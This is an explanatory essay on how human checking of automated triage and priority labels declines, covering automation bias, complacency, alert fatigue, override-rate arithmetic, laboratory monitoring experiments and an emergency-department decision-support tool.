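# How human checking of automated triage and priority labels declines in practice

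## Priority labels, the people who check them, and how checking is measured

Triage is the sorting of cases by urgency so that staff deal with the most urgent first. Hospitals, ambulance services, welfare offices and software teams do it because cases arrive faster than staff and other resources become available. The sorting produces a priority label, the category or score that fixes a case's place in the queue. Software, a written protocol or a person may set the label. Any of them can get it wrong, so organisations commonly name a reviewer, whose job includes checking labels and changing the wrong ones. It is hard to establish whether reviewers keep this up over months and years. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of labels that reviewers change, but it can fall because the labels have improved or because reviewers are checking less carefully.

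### From input to queue position

Most American emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. *Chapter 3. Introduction to the Emergency Severity Index*, from an older handbook, reduces the sorting to four questions. Is the patient dying? Is this someone who shouldn't wait? How many resources, such as laboratory tests or scans, will the patient need? What are the vital signs?

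Suppose a woman with diabetes comes in feeling weak and shaky. The triage nurse sees that she is not dying and judges that she can wait. She will probably need blood tests and intravenous fluids, which count as two resources, and her pulse and breathing look normal, so the nurse assigns her level 3. She then waits behind everyone at levels 1 and 2. If her blood sugar is dangerously low, the nurse has given her a lower priority than she needs, which is under-triage. Over-triage is the opposite mistake, and it delays the people behind a patient who could have waited longer.

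A colleague could catch the mistake before the label takes effect, by looking at the woman or her record before she joins the queue. The scale has a small check of this kind built in. The fifth edition of the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts more weight on abnormal vital signs in patients whom the nurse has first placed at a less urgent level. A nurse can also check afterwards, by going round the waiting room and moving someone up, but this depends on looking at patients who, judging by their labels, can be left alone. Level 3 is the woman's default label, the priority that stands unless somebody reviews her case. Later still, senior staff can carry out a sampled audit, in which they score a random batch of last month's records again. This is too late to help the woman, but a large enough sample gives an estimate of how often the labels are wrong.

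A check on every case may not be the strongest of these. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, distinguishes a reviewer who checks each output from a supervisor who watches aggregate behaviour. It reports repeated warnings in the literature that review of each output becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads fluently. A supervisor who examines a small sample closely may therefore learn more than a reviewer who rushes through many cases.

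### Bias, complacency, fatigue and drift

Researchers use several terms, often loosely, for failures of checking. Automation bias means following a wrong automated recommendation (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of biased hiring software, uses a definition from Mosier and colleagues that attributes automation bias to people relying on the machine's cue instead of looking and thinking for themselves. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026) describes an inexperienced nurse on a ward who delays reporting a patient's slow deterioration because the system has flagged nothing.

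Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants, usually after the system has been reliable. Checking less is not always a mistake, since reviewers have other work and errors may be rare enough to justify it. According to Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people who use imperfect decision support are least likely to catch its errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when their shift is nearly over. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, finds that definitions of complacency share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. The third element is a problem because a reviewer who stops opening records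 in a month when every label happens to be right is already complacent, even though no failure will reveal it.

Researchers disagree about where automation bias ends and complacency begins. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate them by the type of machine error, so that wrong advice triggers automation bias and missing advice reflects complacency. Mosier's definition differs because it also counts a person's failure to notice a problem the machine missed as automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats the two as overlapping phenomena with attention at the centre of both. It is simplest to use "complacency" for a habit of looking too rarely across many cases, and "automation bias" for a wrong decision in one case. The habit makes the wrong decision more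 likely, but a reviewer can also read a whole record and still defer to the score.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings after receiving many, especially repeated or false ones. It leads people to dismiss a machine's output, whereas automation bias leads them to accept it. Limongi gives the example of a nurse who, after weeks of false alarms, reflexively dismisses her third sepsis alert in one night for patients she has examined and found stable.

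Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for this. The first is overload, in which clinicians have too many uninformative messages to sort through. The second is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert as they get used to it. The study used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. The likelihood of accepting a reminder dropped by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Clinicians' responses to newly launched reminders did not decline over time either, though this part of the analysis covered only six reminders and 46 clinicians.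 These results suggest that clutter and repetition matter more than the passing of time.

"Override" means different things in research on alerts and in the review of priority labels. In alert research it means dismissing a warning, so a 90% override rate means that doctors dismissed nine warnings in ten. In label review it means changing the label, so a 90% rate would mean that either nine labels in ten were wrong or the reviewers were. Alert researchers also disagree about what a high override rate shows. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of drug safety, includes high override rates in its definition of alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* objects that a clinician may dismiss an alert because it is a duplicate, because the exception is already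 known, or because the clinical decision is sound. The objection seems right, because defining fatigue by the override rate makes it impossible to test whether fatigue caused the overrides.

Procedural drift, the gradual separation of what staff do from what the written procedure says, can happen without automation and among attentive staff. In the preface to its handbook, the Emergency Nurses Association describes how triage nurses in increasingly crowded departments tended to set levels by how many beds were free instead of by the patient's condition. A nurse who does this may be paying close attention but using the wrong criterion. The association responded by changing the procedure and cutting wording that had encouraged nurses to think about beds.

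### Declining, thin and absent review

All of this can leave an organisation with reviewers who change very few labels. Three quite different histories may lie behind that.

Three hypothetical offices sort incoming cases with software, and in each, staff changed 0.4% of the labels last month. In the first, the same six people have done the reviewing since launch, and the share they change has fallen from 1.6% in the first month. In the second, reviewers have changed 0.4% since the opening week, because each has 300 cases to clear before lunch and has time to open only a few. In the third, the procedure calls for a daily review, but management moved the reviewers to other work in the spring (or never appointed any), and the few changes follow telephone complaints from applicants. Only the first office shows a decline in checking by the same people. Refresher training might help there, but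 it would not help the second office, which needs more reviewing hours or fewer cases, or the third, which has no reviewers.

Last month's override rate is the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs override figures going back to launch, figures for each reviewer, and evidence of whether anyone was on duty.

Published data seldom show whether individual checkers change over time. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, reports that at two large academic medical centres the share of drug-allergy alerts that prescribers dismissed rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. This is a real trend at the hospital level, but prescribers join and leave over nine years, so it does not show that any one of them changed. Ancker and colleagues' sample had 55 clinicians in 2010 and 90 in 2012, and the share of nurse practitioners rose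 from 11% in 2010 to 17% in 2013. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, so hiring alone could change the average even if no individual behaved differently.

In the same records, the median clinician accepted 0.0% of drug alerts in every year of the study. The clinics had used their record system since 2003, but the data begin in 2010, so any steep decline in the early years would not appear. The six new reminders are better evidence because the researchers could follow them from launch. In one study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall after launch, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

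Staff can also ignore a system without being fatigued by it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, some participants reported less fatigue from poor-quality alerts, and one explained that staff did not rely on them in the first place.

### Two formulas

A little arithmetic shows why the override rate is so ambiguous. Let *N* be the number of labels and *p* the share that are wrong. Let *r* be the checking rate, the share of labels that reviewers examine against the underlying case, and *d* the detection rate, the share of wrong labels that a reviewer recognises and corrects after opening the case. There are *N·p* wrong labels. Reviewers open a share *r* of them and correct a share *d* of those, so they fix *N·p·r·d* and leave the rest:

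missed errors = *N·p*·(1 − *r·d*)

If reviewers never change a label that was right, every change is a correction, and dividing the corrections by *N* gives

override rate = *r·p·d*

Take an office with 1,000 labels a day, of which 2% are wrong, and reviewers who recognise 80% of the errors that they open.

| Situation | Error rate *p* | Checking rate *r* | Detection rate *d* | Override rate | Missed errors a day |
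|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers open every case | 2% | 100% | 0.8 | 1.6% | 4 |
| Reviewers open half the cases | 2% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8% | 12 |
| Software makes half as many errors | 1% | 100% | 0.8 | 0.8% | 2 |
| Reviewers open every case but recognise half as many errors | 2% | 100% | 0.4 | 0.8% | 12 |

The override rate falls from 1.6% to 0.8% in each of the last three rows. Missed errors rise from 4 a day to 12 when reviewers skip half the cases, but fall to 2 when the software improves. A manager who sees only this drop in the override rate therefore cannot tell whether the service has become much worse or somewhat better. Skipping cases has the same effect as glancing at them, because *r* and *d* appear in both formulas only as a product.

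Unlike the reviewers assumed so far, real reviewers sometimes change a label that was right. If they do so for just 1% of the correct labels they open, full checking yields about 10 wrong changes a day on top of the 16 good ones. The override rate rises to 2.6%, and nearly four in ten changes replace a correct label with a wrong one. Real reviewers also choose which cases to open. A skilled reviewer might open only the 100 oddest cases and find half of the day's errors, about as many as they would find by opening 500 at random. Strictly, *r* in the missed-error formula should therefore be the share of wrong labels that reviewers open, which may be well above the share of all labels they open.

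### What each measure can show

The override rate is easy to collect and useful if someone also knows how often the labels are wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that generative models write and test, recommends comparing the two, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That inference is sound over thousands of labels but unfair over a hundred, because a reviewer who opens every case in the office above still has about a one-in-five chance of finding nothing to change. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high override rate is not good in itself either, and recommends pairing such metrics with qualitative reviews of cases.

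A reviewer may change a label without understanding what was wrong with it. In the experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 260 people received applicants' scores from a supposed hiring algorithm. Those whose algorithm was biased changed more scores than the others did, yet when the researchers asked directly, about 60% of this group had not noticed the bias. Reviewers also sometimes see an error and leave it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists, as one condition of real oversight, that reviewers working under a throughput target can override the system without harming their careers. If overriding could harm their careers, a low override rate may reflect caution about their jobs.

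Time per item is useful mainly for detecting checks that were too quick to be real. If the median time spent on long referral letters is four seconds, at least half of them were not read in full. Longer times are much less informative, because an item may be open while the reviewer is reading carefully or is away from the desk. Faster checking can also be just as accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people given a new display for verifying an AI agent's work found errors faster, with no meaningful effect on accuracy. They also reported more confidence, which is a good reason not to measure checking by asking reviewers how thorough they were.

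A log of records opened comes closest to measuring the checking rate itself, and it can expose a review that never takes place, but it doesn't measure whether reviewers detect errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers supervising an AI agent, separates perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they did to find evidence) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed a planted defect). Opening a record is behavioural oversight, which can fall far short of effective oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them.

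Auditors can read written comments, and a note that cites a blood pressure from page three is fair evidence that someone reached that page. But where reviewers write only when they disagree, their agreements leave no written record, and those agreements include every error they missed. Limongi argues that when a system requires staff to justify every disagreement, they learn that agreeing is less work, so a rule meant to document checking could lower the override rate.

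Checking labels against later outcomes uses information from outside the review. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, judged triage levels by what happened to patients afterwards, across 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California. A level 3 visit counted as under-triage if the patient went on to need one of a defined list of critical treatments. The woman with diabetes would have counted once staff gave her concentrated dextrose, the most common drug among under-triaged visits of this type. By these definitions, 32.2% of visits had the wrong level, with 28.9% too high and 3.3% too low. Clinicians who did not know the algorithm's results checked 200 records by hand, and agreement was 96%.

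This method relies on hindsight, because it assumes that the nurse could have known exactly what the patient would need, and some patients get worse after a reasonable decision. It also can't be used to tell whether a department's labels are good because its triage nurses are accurate or because a reviewer corrects them. Outcomes are more informative when combined with the override rate. If auditors score the labels that stood after review, the share still wrong is *p*·(1 − *r·d*), and adding the override rate gives *p*, the share wrong to begin with. In the office above, if 0.8% of labels were overridden and 1.2% were still wrong, then 2% were wrong to begin with and reviewers caught 40% of them. If only 0.2% were still wrong, then 1% were wrong to begin with and reviewers caught 80% of them. This works only where wrong labels have a visible outcome, and there may be none when a welfare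 applicant is placed too low and gives up.

Seeded errors are known wrong items placed in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. They measure the product *r·d* directly, since a reviewer has to open the case and recognise the fault. Eight overrides a day with a 40% catch rate imply 20 wrong labels and 12 missed; with an 80% catch rate they imply 10 and 2. The inference holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, and obvious ones will inflate the catch rate. Reviewers who know about the practice may also start looking for planted errors, and in a live service someone has to withdraw each missed one before a colleague acts on it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends following the catch rate over time, which would largely distinguish the three offices, provided the seeding began at launch and the results were kept for each reviewer. The catch rate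 would fall for the same six people in the first office and be low throughout in the second. In the third, the planted errors would stay in the queue until whoever planted them removed them.

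## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor reliable automation

The idea that people check a machine less once it has proved reliable comes largely from experiments in flight simulators. The experimenter makes the automation fail on purpose and can count how many failures each participant catches, much as a manager could do by planting known errors in a queue. But the sessions last only minutes or hours, and few of the participants do such work for a living.

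### Steady automation and changing automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a flight simulation run on a personal computer. Each person did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, throughout four half-hour sessions, while for the others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant detection rate were catching substantially fewer of the routine's misses than those whose rate kept changing.

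The steady group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so the experiment did not quite test whether reliable automation makes people careless, as retellings often claim. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, cite the 1993 paper as a case of people being insensitive to a system's reliability, and elsewhere as support for the view that people adapt well. The effect also depended on participants having other work to do. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently regardless of the automation's reliability. This matters for triage because a clerk who only reviews labels is in a different position from a nurse who reviews them between patients.

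Real systems may fail once in a shift, or not at all. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore gave each person only one failure to catch. Among participants who had several tasks to handle, fewer noticed the failure when it came late in a half-hour session than when it came early. This may be because they grew complacent as the automation kept working, but they may also have been tired from sitting at a screen for longer, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

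Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, looked more closely at change over time by having participants return for further sessions. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, and the researchers also tested whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring got worse as the system became more reliable and as people gained experience with it. It was also worse on displays that took more mental effort to read. Trust rose with reliability. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation that seems to describe the same two studies, adds that people who reported more trust in automation and more frequent use of it monitored less well overall. Three sessions is long for a laboratory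 study, but a triage nurse would have more exposure than that within a week of starting work.

### A lower catch rate can go with fewer missed failures

Onnasch and colleagues made a more detailed comparison. They gave 65 engineering students a similar simulation, with 16 engine malfunctions in each of three ten-minute blocks. A control group of 13 had no alarm. Four other groups of 13 had an alarm that signalled between 68.75% and 93.75% of the malfunctions and stayed silent for the rest. The published percentages convert into counts:

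| Malfunctions the alarm signalled | Silent malfunctions, whole group | Caught by participants | Not caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 195 | 146 | 49 | 75% |
| 75% | 156 | 110 | 46 | 71% |
| 87.5% | 78 | 45 | 33 | 58% |
| 93.75% | 39 | 20 | 19 | 51% |

The share of failures that people caught for themselves fell from three-quarters to half as the alarm improved. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, partly because the 13 people in the last row had only three silent malfunctions each. The number of failures that nobody caught also fell, from 49 to 19. Onnasch and colleagues criticise earlier experiments, including Bailey and Scerbo's, for scoring the person alone when person and machine do the job together. Every group with an alarm did better overall than the group without one. A hospital told only that its staff now caught half of the software's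 errors, down from three-quarters, would not know that fewer patients were affected.

The researchers also tracked where people looked. In the two groups with the best alarms, the share of viewing time spent on the engine gauges was low in the first block and stayed about the same. These people resembled the hypothetical office where review was thin from the opening week. They spent the time on the tracking task instead, although by the last block they were tracking no better than anyone else. The group with the 93.75% alarm did not think it was perfect, and estimated its reliability at 87% on average.

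*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested the hypothesis that more reliable automation increases mind wandering by creating complacency. The experiment, with 16 volunteers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, found that mind wandering did not depend on reliability, though 16 people is a small sample for ruling out an effect.

### Rare faults are hard to find without any machine

People might miss the errors of a good system simply because those errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects without automated advice, a task loosely modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything learn to stop searching sooner, and they stop too soon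 on the few pictures that contain a tool.

The percentages for pictures of tools won't carry over exactly to priority labels, but the direction of the effect probably will. When software improves, wrong labels become rarer, and the detection rate *d* can fall even among reviewers who have no opinion of the software. The total number of missed errors may still fall, as in the table above. If 10% of 1,000 labels are wrong, a miss rate of 16% leaves 16 errors, while if 1% are wrong, a miss rate of 30% leaves three.

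Several of the complacency experiments are ambiguous because making automation more reliable also makes its failures rarer. The poorer monitoring of highly reliable systems in Bailey and Scerbo's studies could therefore come from trust, rarity or both. But in the 1993 experiment, people whose automation was constantly poor met more failures than people whose automation alternated between poor and good, so if they still did worse, rarity cannot be the cause.

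### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known medical experiment in this area, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

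Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating to 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of those mammograms.

Correct advice had raised the higher figure, so the fall does not measure the harm from wrong advice alone. Unaided readers might have scored somewhere in between. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small, and the researchers had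 deliberately filled the test set with errors, but this is the right comparison for measuring the harm from wrong advice.

Dratsch's design does not show that the ten correct suggestions made readers less careful, because all 27 radiologists saw the same ten, with no comparison group. To isolate the effect of earlier exposure, the researchers would have had to randomly assign some readers to a run of correct suggestions and others to a run containing mistakes, or to no run, and then give everyone the same wrong suggestions. The readers may have followed bad advice because the correct suggestions had led them to trust the system, or because they would have followed advice from any source that sounded competent. Sánchez describes another experiment that makes the second explanation quite plausible. The same incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers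 attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

The mammogram study is therefore good evidence of automation bias in single cases but weak evidence that checking declines. Its figures also can't serve as an estimate for a working clinic. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient.

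### Skill after the machine is switched off

A reviewer who keeps checking may also become worse at spotting problems. Budzyń and colleagues studied this in 2025 at four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to flag possible growths during colonoscopy. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. They compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after, and included only colonoscopies done without AI.

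Nineteen experienced endoscopists performed 1,443 such procedures. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association with exposure to AI remained after adjustment for other measured differences.

The doctors worked without a machine in the procedures that the researchers counted, so the result can't be explained by reliance on a prompt that failed to appear. It reflects the doctors' unaided ability or habits. In the formulas for missed errors, this effect would lower the detection rate *d* and leave the checking rate *r* unchanged, so a manager who ordered staff to open more records would be addressing the wrong problem.

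It is much less certain that AI caused the fall, because the researchers did not assign anyone at random. Sánchez lists time trends, season and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. The change in the mix of patients seems to me the most serious of these.

Once a centre has the software, staff have some reason for leaving it off in a given procedure. If they left it off for patients who were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would fall even if no one's skill changed. The 19 endoscopists also averaged only about 34 unassisted procedures each in the later period, and the whole fall amounts to roughly two patients per doctor, too few to show that any particular doctor had got worse. Sánchez searched for other direct evidence on the loss of skill after exposure to AI, found none, and treats this study as an early signal.

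### When it pays to stop checking

Checking less can also be a reasonable choice about where to spend effort. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, separate limits of attention from decisions, and note that people tend to keep mental effort to a minimum. They also cite earlier work in which people trusted automation unduly more often when its output was harder to verify. If checking has a price, people will do less of it as the price goes up, and sometimes they will be right to. (Programmers who review AI-written code are the subject of the same dispute.)

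The argument can be put exactly. Let *L* be the loss when a wrong label stands, and *c* the cost of one check, in the same units. With the error rate *p* and the detection rate *d* as before, checking pays as long as

*p·d·L* > *c*

The reviewer does not know *p* and has to estimate it from experience. Suppose she starts with no idea, and regards every error rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* labels in a row are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Weighting each possible rate by that chance and taking the average gives

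estimated error rate = ∫*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Take *d* = 0.8 and a loss 100 times the cost of a check, so *L* = 100*c*.

| Correct labels in a row | Estimated error rate | Expected saving from the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40*c* |
| 8 | 10% | 8*c* |
| 38 | 2.5% | 2*c* |
| 78 | 1.25% | 1*c* |
| 158 | 0.625% | 0.5*c* |

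At *n* = 78, the next check is only just worth the time it takes, and later checks are not. A reviewer who stops there is not being lazy or inattentive, because in a busy department the time goes to patients who need it more.

The stopping point depends heavily on the inputs. If a wrong label costs 1,000 times as much as a check, she should continue until *n* = 798. If she starts from a supplier's estimate of a 2% error rate, and gives it the weight of 48 correct labels already seen, she should stop after only 30 more. The rule also assumes that she knows the 78 labels were correct, but she knows only that she found no errors in them, and with *d* = 0.8 she would miss a fifth of any errors. Allowing for missed errors moves the stopping point to about 98.

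*L* is a more troubling input, because the reviewer spends *c* of her own time while the patient bears most of the loss. If she feels only a tenth of that loss, *L* is 10*c* to her and she stops checking after six labels, which is rational for her but bad for the hospital. This also casts some doubt on laboratory results, because in an experiment with no patients, a wrong rating has almost no consequences for the participant, who has little reason to check carefully.

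### The reviewer who stops checking stops learning

Even with better inputs, the rule is flawed because it includes only the value of the error a check might catch today, and omits what the reviewer would learn about the error rate by checking. Once she stops checking, her estimate stays at 1.25% even if the software's error rate changes.

Suppose the true error rate is 1% when she stops checking, and an update then raises it to 5%. Each check would now cost *c* and save 4*c* on average, so an office with 1,000 labels a day would lose a net 3,000*c* daily by leaving them all unchecked. She would not see this from her own work. She might learn of it from complaints or from patients who deteriorate, but only where wrong labels are discovered without her checks.

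Checking a few labels may remain worthwhile long after checking every label has stopped being so. If she had kept checking 20 random labels a day, she would have lost 0.2*c* per check, or 4*c* a day, while the error rate was still 1%. In the first five days after the update, she would have found about four errors, compared with about one in the same number of days before it.

The rule can fail even if the software never changes. If the true error rate is 2% from the start, a check is always worth 1.6*c* and the reviewer should continue. But about one reviewer in five would see 78 correct labels in a row by luck and stop. Reviewers who overestimate the error rate keep checking and discover their mistake, while those who stop because they underestimate it do not. Across a large staff, the mistakes that last are therefore those that lead reviewers to stop checking.

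Even people who check every item are slow to notice when an automated aid becomes less reliable. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. After a training phase, the aid's reliability stayed the same or dropped, without warning, by 5 or 10 percentage points, and participants pressed a button when they judged that it had got worse. After 40 screens, half of them had pressed the button if the drop was about 10 points. After 100 screens, the drop needed for half to have pressed it was 2.5 points if the aid had started at 75% reliability and 4.6 points if it had started at 90%.

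People with the poorer aid were quicker to report a decline partly because they were readier to report one that had not happened, so the difference does not show that people with the better aid were complacent. In the fitted model of Tan and colleagues, after 100 screens with no drop, a typical participant had a 31% chance of having reported one with the 75% aid and a 9% chance with the 90% aid. For a 10-point drop, the two chances were almost the same, at 91% and 94%. Good early performance made people slower to believe in a small decline, but they could still see a large one if they were still looking.

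The decision rule also assumes that people revise their opinion of a system as they get new evidence. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes an experiment in which participants received immediate feedback on their performance while the reliability of their automated aid changed from block to block. Their trust depended on how reliable the aid had been at the start and did not follow the later changes. Trust is an attitude, and participants may have checked the aid more or less than their trust would suggest. But if first impressions persist even with feedback, an early run of correct labels could influence a reviewer's checking for longer than the decision rule implies.

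## Computer recommendations and alerts in hospital triage

Participants in a laboratory experiment see a few dozen to a few hundred automated suggestions. A triage nurse whose department uses a recommendation tool may see that many in a week, and keep seeing them for years. If people check less after a long run of good advice, emergency departments are an obvious place to look for this decline. Hospitals also use alerts, which flag only some patients and are often wrong, and for these, researchers have measured how responses change over time.

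### From complaint to recommended level

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool used in three emergency departments in one American health system. Suppose the woman with diabetes, weak and shaky, arrives at one of them. The nurse enters her complaint, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure. The software adds her age, sex, known medical problems and how she arrived. A model built for that department then estimates the probability of three outcomes: critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care; emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department; and admission to hospital.

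If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The recommendation appears within seconds, with a short written explanation of which facts about the patient raised or lowered the estimate. The nurse can agree or assign a different level.

The nurse's check is useful mainly because she has information that the model lacks. Levin and colleagues do not list blood sugar among the model's inputs. If the woman's blood sugar is dangerously low, the nurse may find out with a finger-prick test, while the model receives a normal pulse and normal breathing. The nurse can also see whether a patient is grey or confused.

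Some disagreements between nurses and the tool come from different criteria rather than error. The Emergency Severity Index separates levels 3 to 5 by how many resources a patient will need, whereas the tool separates them by how likely the patient is to be admitted. A patient who needs blood tests and fluids but will almost certainly go home is a 3 on the Index, but the tool might assign a 4. A nurse who changes that 4 to a 3 is following the Index.

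Checking also means something different in triage. A clerk who reviews referrals can skip the record altogether, but a triage nurse has usually met the patient before the recommendation appears. Over the years, she could lose the habit of deciding on a level herself before reading the one on the screen, and a log of records opened would not show this.

### Three departments before and after

The main study of this tool, which its makers sell as TriageGO, is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* by Taylor and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025). They compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after, 174,648 visits in all. The counts below come from Levin and colleagues, who used the same data, except for the first row, which is the totals minus the other two rows.

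| Level assigned by the nurse | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (high acuity) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 (low acuity) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

Before the change, nurses gave a high-acuity level to 78.8% of the patients who turned out to need critical care. Afterwards, they gave one to 83.1%. They did this while giving high-acuity levels to a smaller share of patients overall, so by this measure they were sorting patients better.

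The size of the shift towards levels 4 and 5 suggests that nurses paid a good deal of attention to the tool, although a before-and-after comparison can't prove it. Seasonal differences could also affect the comparison. Rollout ran from May 2021 to April 2023, and a department that started in May would have a "before" period of winter and spring and an "after" period of summer and autumn. For a department that started in May 2021, the "before" period also included a pandemic winter. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press article that quotes the paper at length, the researchers acknowledged seasonal trends as a possible confounder and did not track patients after they left the department.

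The manufacturer funded the study, and the follow-up paper by Levin and colleagues lists two companies, Danaher Diagnostics and Radiometer, among its affiliations. These ties make an independent repetition desirable, though they are no reason to doubt the counts. Repetition would be especially useful for the subgroup results, because researchers have to choose how to define the subgroups.

The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 minutes of that drop to the tool after adjustment. The departments treated 7,795 more patients, an increase of 9.6%, without more staff or space. Levin and colleagues estimate that the operating margin rose by $12.6 million under the accounting a hospital manager would use, but by only $0.9 million under the accounting common in public policy, which assigns the same average cost to every visit.

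Spreading the same staff hours over 9.6% more visits leaves about 9% less time for each. A tool can therefore reduce the time staff have to review its recommendations, even if their attitude to it doesn't change. It is unknown whether triage nurses in these departments lost time this way, because the saving may have come at later stages of the visit.

### Why frequent agreement is not proof of absent checking

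Taylor and colleagues also grouped nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. The high-agreement group generally did better than the tool would have done alone, while the lower-agreement group did worse. A low override rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that nurses are neglecting to check the tool.

Suppose the tool labels 1,000 patients and gets 100 wrong, and every change a nurse makes either corrects a wrong label or makes a right one wrong. A nurse who accepts every label agrees with the tool 100% of the time and leaves 100 wrong, the same as the tool alone. A second nurse changes 80 labels, correcting 65 and introducing 15 errors, so she agrees 92% of the time and leaves 50 wrong. A third changes 300, correcting 70 and introducing 230 errors. She agrees 70% of the time and leaves 260 wrong, by far the worst result of the three, even though she corrected the most of the tool's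 errors.

Nurses who accepted every recommendation would perform only as well as the tool, so a group that outperforms it must include some who corrected its mistakes. But it may still include nurses who never checked, because a group average can hide them. Nurses can also agree with the tool without deferring to it. A nurse who chooses level 3 before seeing the tool's 3 leaves the same record of agreement in the log as one who accepts the 3 after a glance.

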